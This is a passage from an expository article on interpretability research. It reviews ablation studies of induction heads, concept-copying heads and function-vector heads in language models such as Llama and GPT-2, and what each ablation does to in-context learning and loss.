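Doan and colleagues used similar classification tasks with arbitrary labels, "Foo" for items that follow a pattern and "Bar" for those that don't. The table shows how ablating the top 3 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's induction heads changed the share of each group that the model labelled correctly when the prompt contained ten examples.

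| Task | Item with the pattern | Change for pattern items | Change for other items | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | X H X H | −0.77 | +0.15 | −0.31 |
| Recursion | V D D D | −0.77 | +0.19 | −0.29 |
| Centre-embedding | X B V B X | −0.75 | +0.38 | −0.19 |
| Fruit and animal | grape shark | −0.53 | +0.03 | −0.25 |
| Vegetable and vehicle | pumpkin scooter | −0.63 | +0.18 | −0.22 |

The model got much worse at recognising the pattern but labelled more of the other items correctly, so much of the change is a shift towards answering "Bar". The average, weighting both groups equally, fell by 0.19 to 0.31, far less than the fall for pattern items alone.

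Ablating 250 late repetition neurons had a similar but smaller effect on the pattern items, lowering the share labelled correctly by 0.38 to 0.68. Ablating both the heads and the neurons caused a drop of more than 90 per cent in three of the five tasks. Doan and colleagues suggest that induction heads detect the pattern and then activate the neurons. That is plausible, but removing both components could also do more damage than removing one if they worked independently. Recording the neurons' activations with the induction heads ablated would test this directly.

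### When copying the answer gets in the way

Şahin and colleagues found that a model can learn tasks from examples even when its copying is much weaker. The Hapax model developed function-vector heads, and ablating them hurt its few-shot performance. Its average accuracy on 34 tasks was close to the ordinary model's under normal conditions. When the researchers removed examples whose answer matched the correct one, the Hapax model scored 22.1 per cent and the ordinary model 15.1.

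The second comparison partly measures resistance to copying. In the sentiment task, a text is either positive or negative, so if the right answer is "positive", every remaining example is labelled "negative". The ordinary model's accuracy fell from 64.6 to 2.7 per cent, presumably because it copied the only label it saw. The Hapax model scored 36.8 per cent. It evidently copied the wrong label less often, but this does not mean it was better at identifying sentiment.

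Like the ablations in GPT-2, these results suggest that weakening induction heads need not destroy few-shot learning. But the Hapax model could learn other methods throughout training, whereas GPT-2 can't adjust in this way when a researcher switches off its heads.

### Copying words and copying meanings

Some larger models can also copy a word by its meaning instead of its individual tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* distinguishes token-copying heads from concept-copying heads. For example, suppose a model is copying "waxwing", which is split into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". A token-copying head attends to "w" and copies that token, while a concept-copying head attends to the end of the word, where the model tends to store the word's meaning.

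To tell them apart, the researchers built prompts in which a sequence of random tokens and a word occurred twice, stopping after the first token of the word's second copy. In a corrupted version, they replaced the first half with different tokens, so there was nothing useful to copy. They then inserted one head's output from the original prompt. If the word consists of tokens $c_1, c_2, \dots$, the head's concept-copying score is the average increase in the probability of $c_2$:

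$$S_{\text{concept}} = \overline{P(c_2 \mid \text{head inserted}) - P(c_2 \mid \text{corrupted})}$$

The inserted output comes from the position that predicts $c_1$, so a head that raises the probability of $c_2$ seems to carry information about the rest of the word. For the token-copying score, the researchers used random tokens instead of a word and measured the probability of the next token.

They then ablated each kind of head while the models copied or translated lists of ten words. In Llama-2-7B, the effects separated clearly.

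| Task | Token-copying heads ablated | Concept-copying heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Copying random tokens | Fails | Little effect |
| Copying English words | Little effect | Little effect |
| Translating words | Little effect | Much worse |
| Giving synonyms or antonyms | Little effect | Much worse |

The model could still copy English words after either ablation, because either route can be used to copy them. So a model with a large loss on repeated random blocks may still be able to copy ordinary words.

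Concept-copying heads also do a different job from function-vector heads. Transferring the output of concept-copying heads from one translation prompt to a second made Llama-2-7B translate the first prompt's word into the second prompt's target language. Transferring the output of function-vector heads changed the target language but not the word.

Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B behaved much like Llama-2-7B, but Pythia-6.9B did not. Ablating its token-copying heads also made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, although it could still copy English words. The researchers had no good explanation but suggested that the two routes might be partly fused because Pythia was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for the others.

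GPT-2 was also trained on far less text than the Llama and OLMo models, so if that guess is right, its routes might be fused too. The study did not test GPT-2, and the Pythia result shows that not every model has this separation, so we can't conclude that GPT-2 would paraphrase a passage after losing its induction heads, or that its handling of word meanings would be unaffected.

### More damage later in the text

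Few-shot accuracy and the loss on later tokens measure different abilities. In the larger models of the 12-model comparison, function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot accuracy, but induction heads mattered more for the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, which is the measure Olsson and colleagues used.

Hapax training helps explain the difference. The ordinary model's score on Olsson's measure rose suddenly early in training, while the Hapax model's score got worse. When Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that induction could not predict, the sudden rise disappeared and the Hapax model scored slightly higher. The measure therefore mostly reflects how much a model gains from copying, so a fall in the score after ablation doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost other ways of using context.

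Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, measured the damage at every position instead of only two. They compared three models with up to 3 billion parameters: an ordinary transformer, one that started with few layers and grew by duplicating them, and one that ran some of its layers twice. They ablated 9 per cent of each model's heads and calculated the increase in loss over 4,096 tokens of web text.

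After the first few tokens, ablating function-vector heads initially did more harm than ablating induction heads, but that harm levelled off while the harm from ablating induction heads kept growing. We would expect this if induction heads mainly help by finding earlier matches, since a longer text contains more matches. Induction heads eventually mattered more than function-vector heads in the grown and repeated-layer models, but function-vector heads remained more important throughout the text in the ordinary transformer. For few-shot tasks, function-vector heads mattered more in all three models.

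The ordinary transformer is the closest of the three to GPT-2, so the growing damage may well occur in GPT-2 too, but the point at which one kind of head overtakes the other probably won't be the same. GPT-2 also reads at most 1,024 tokens, a quarter of the length in this experiment. Measuring the loss at each position with Wang's top five heads ablated would show how much of the small average increase in loss on ordinary text, 0.09 nats in GPT-2 small, comes from tokens late in a passage.
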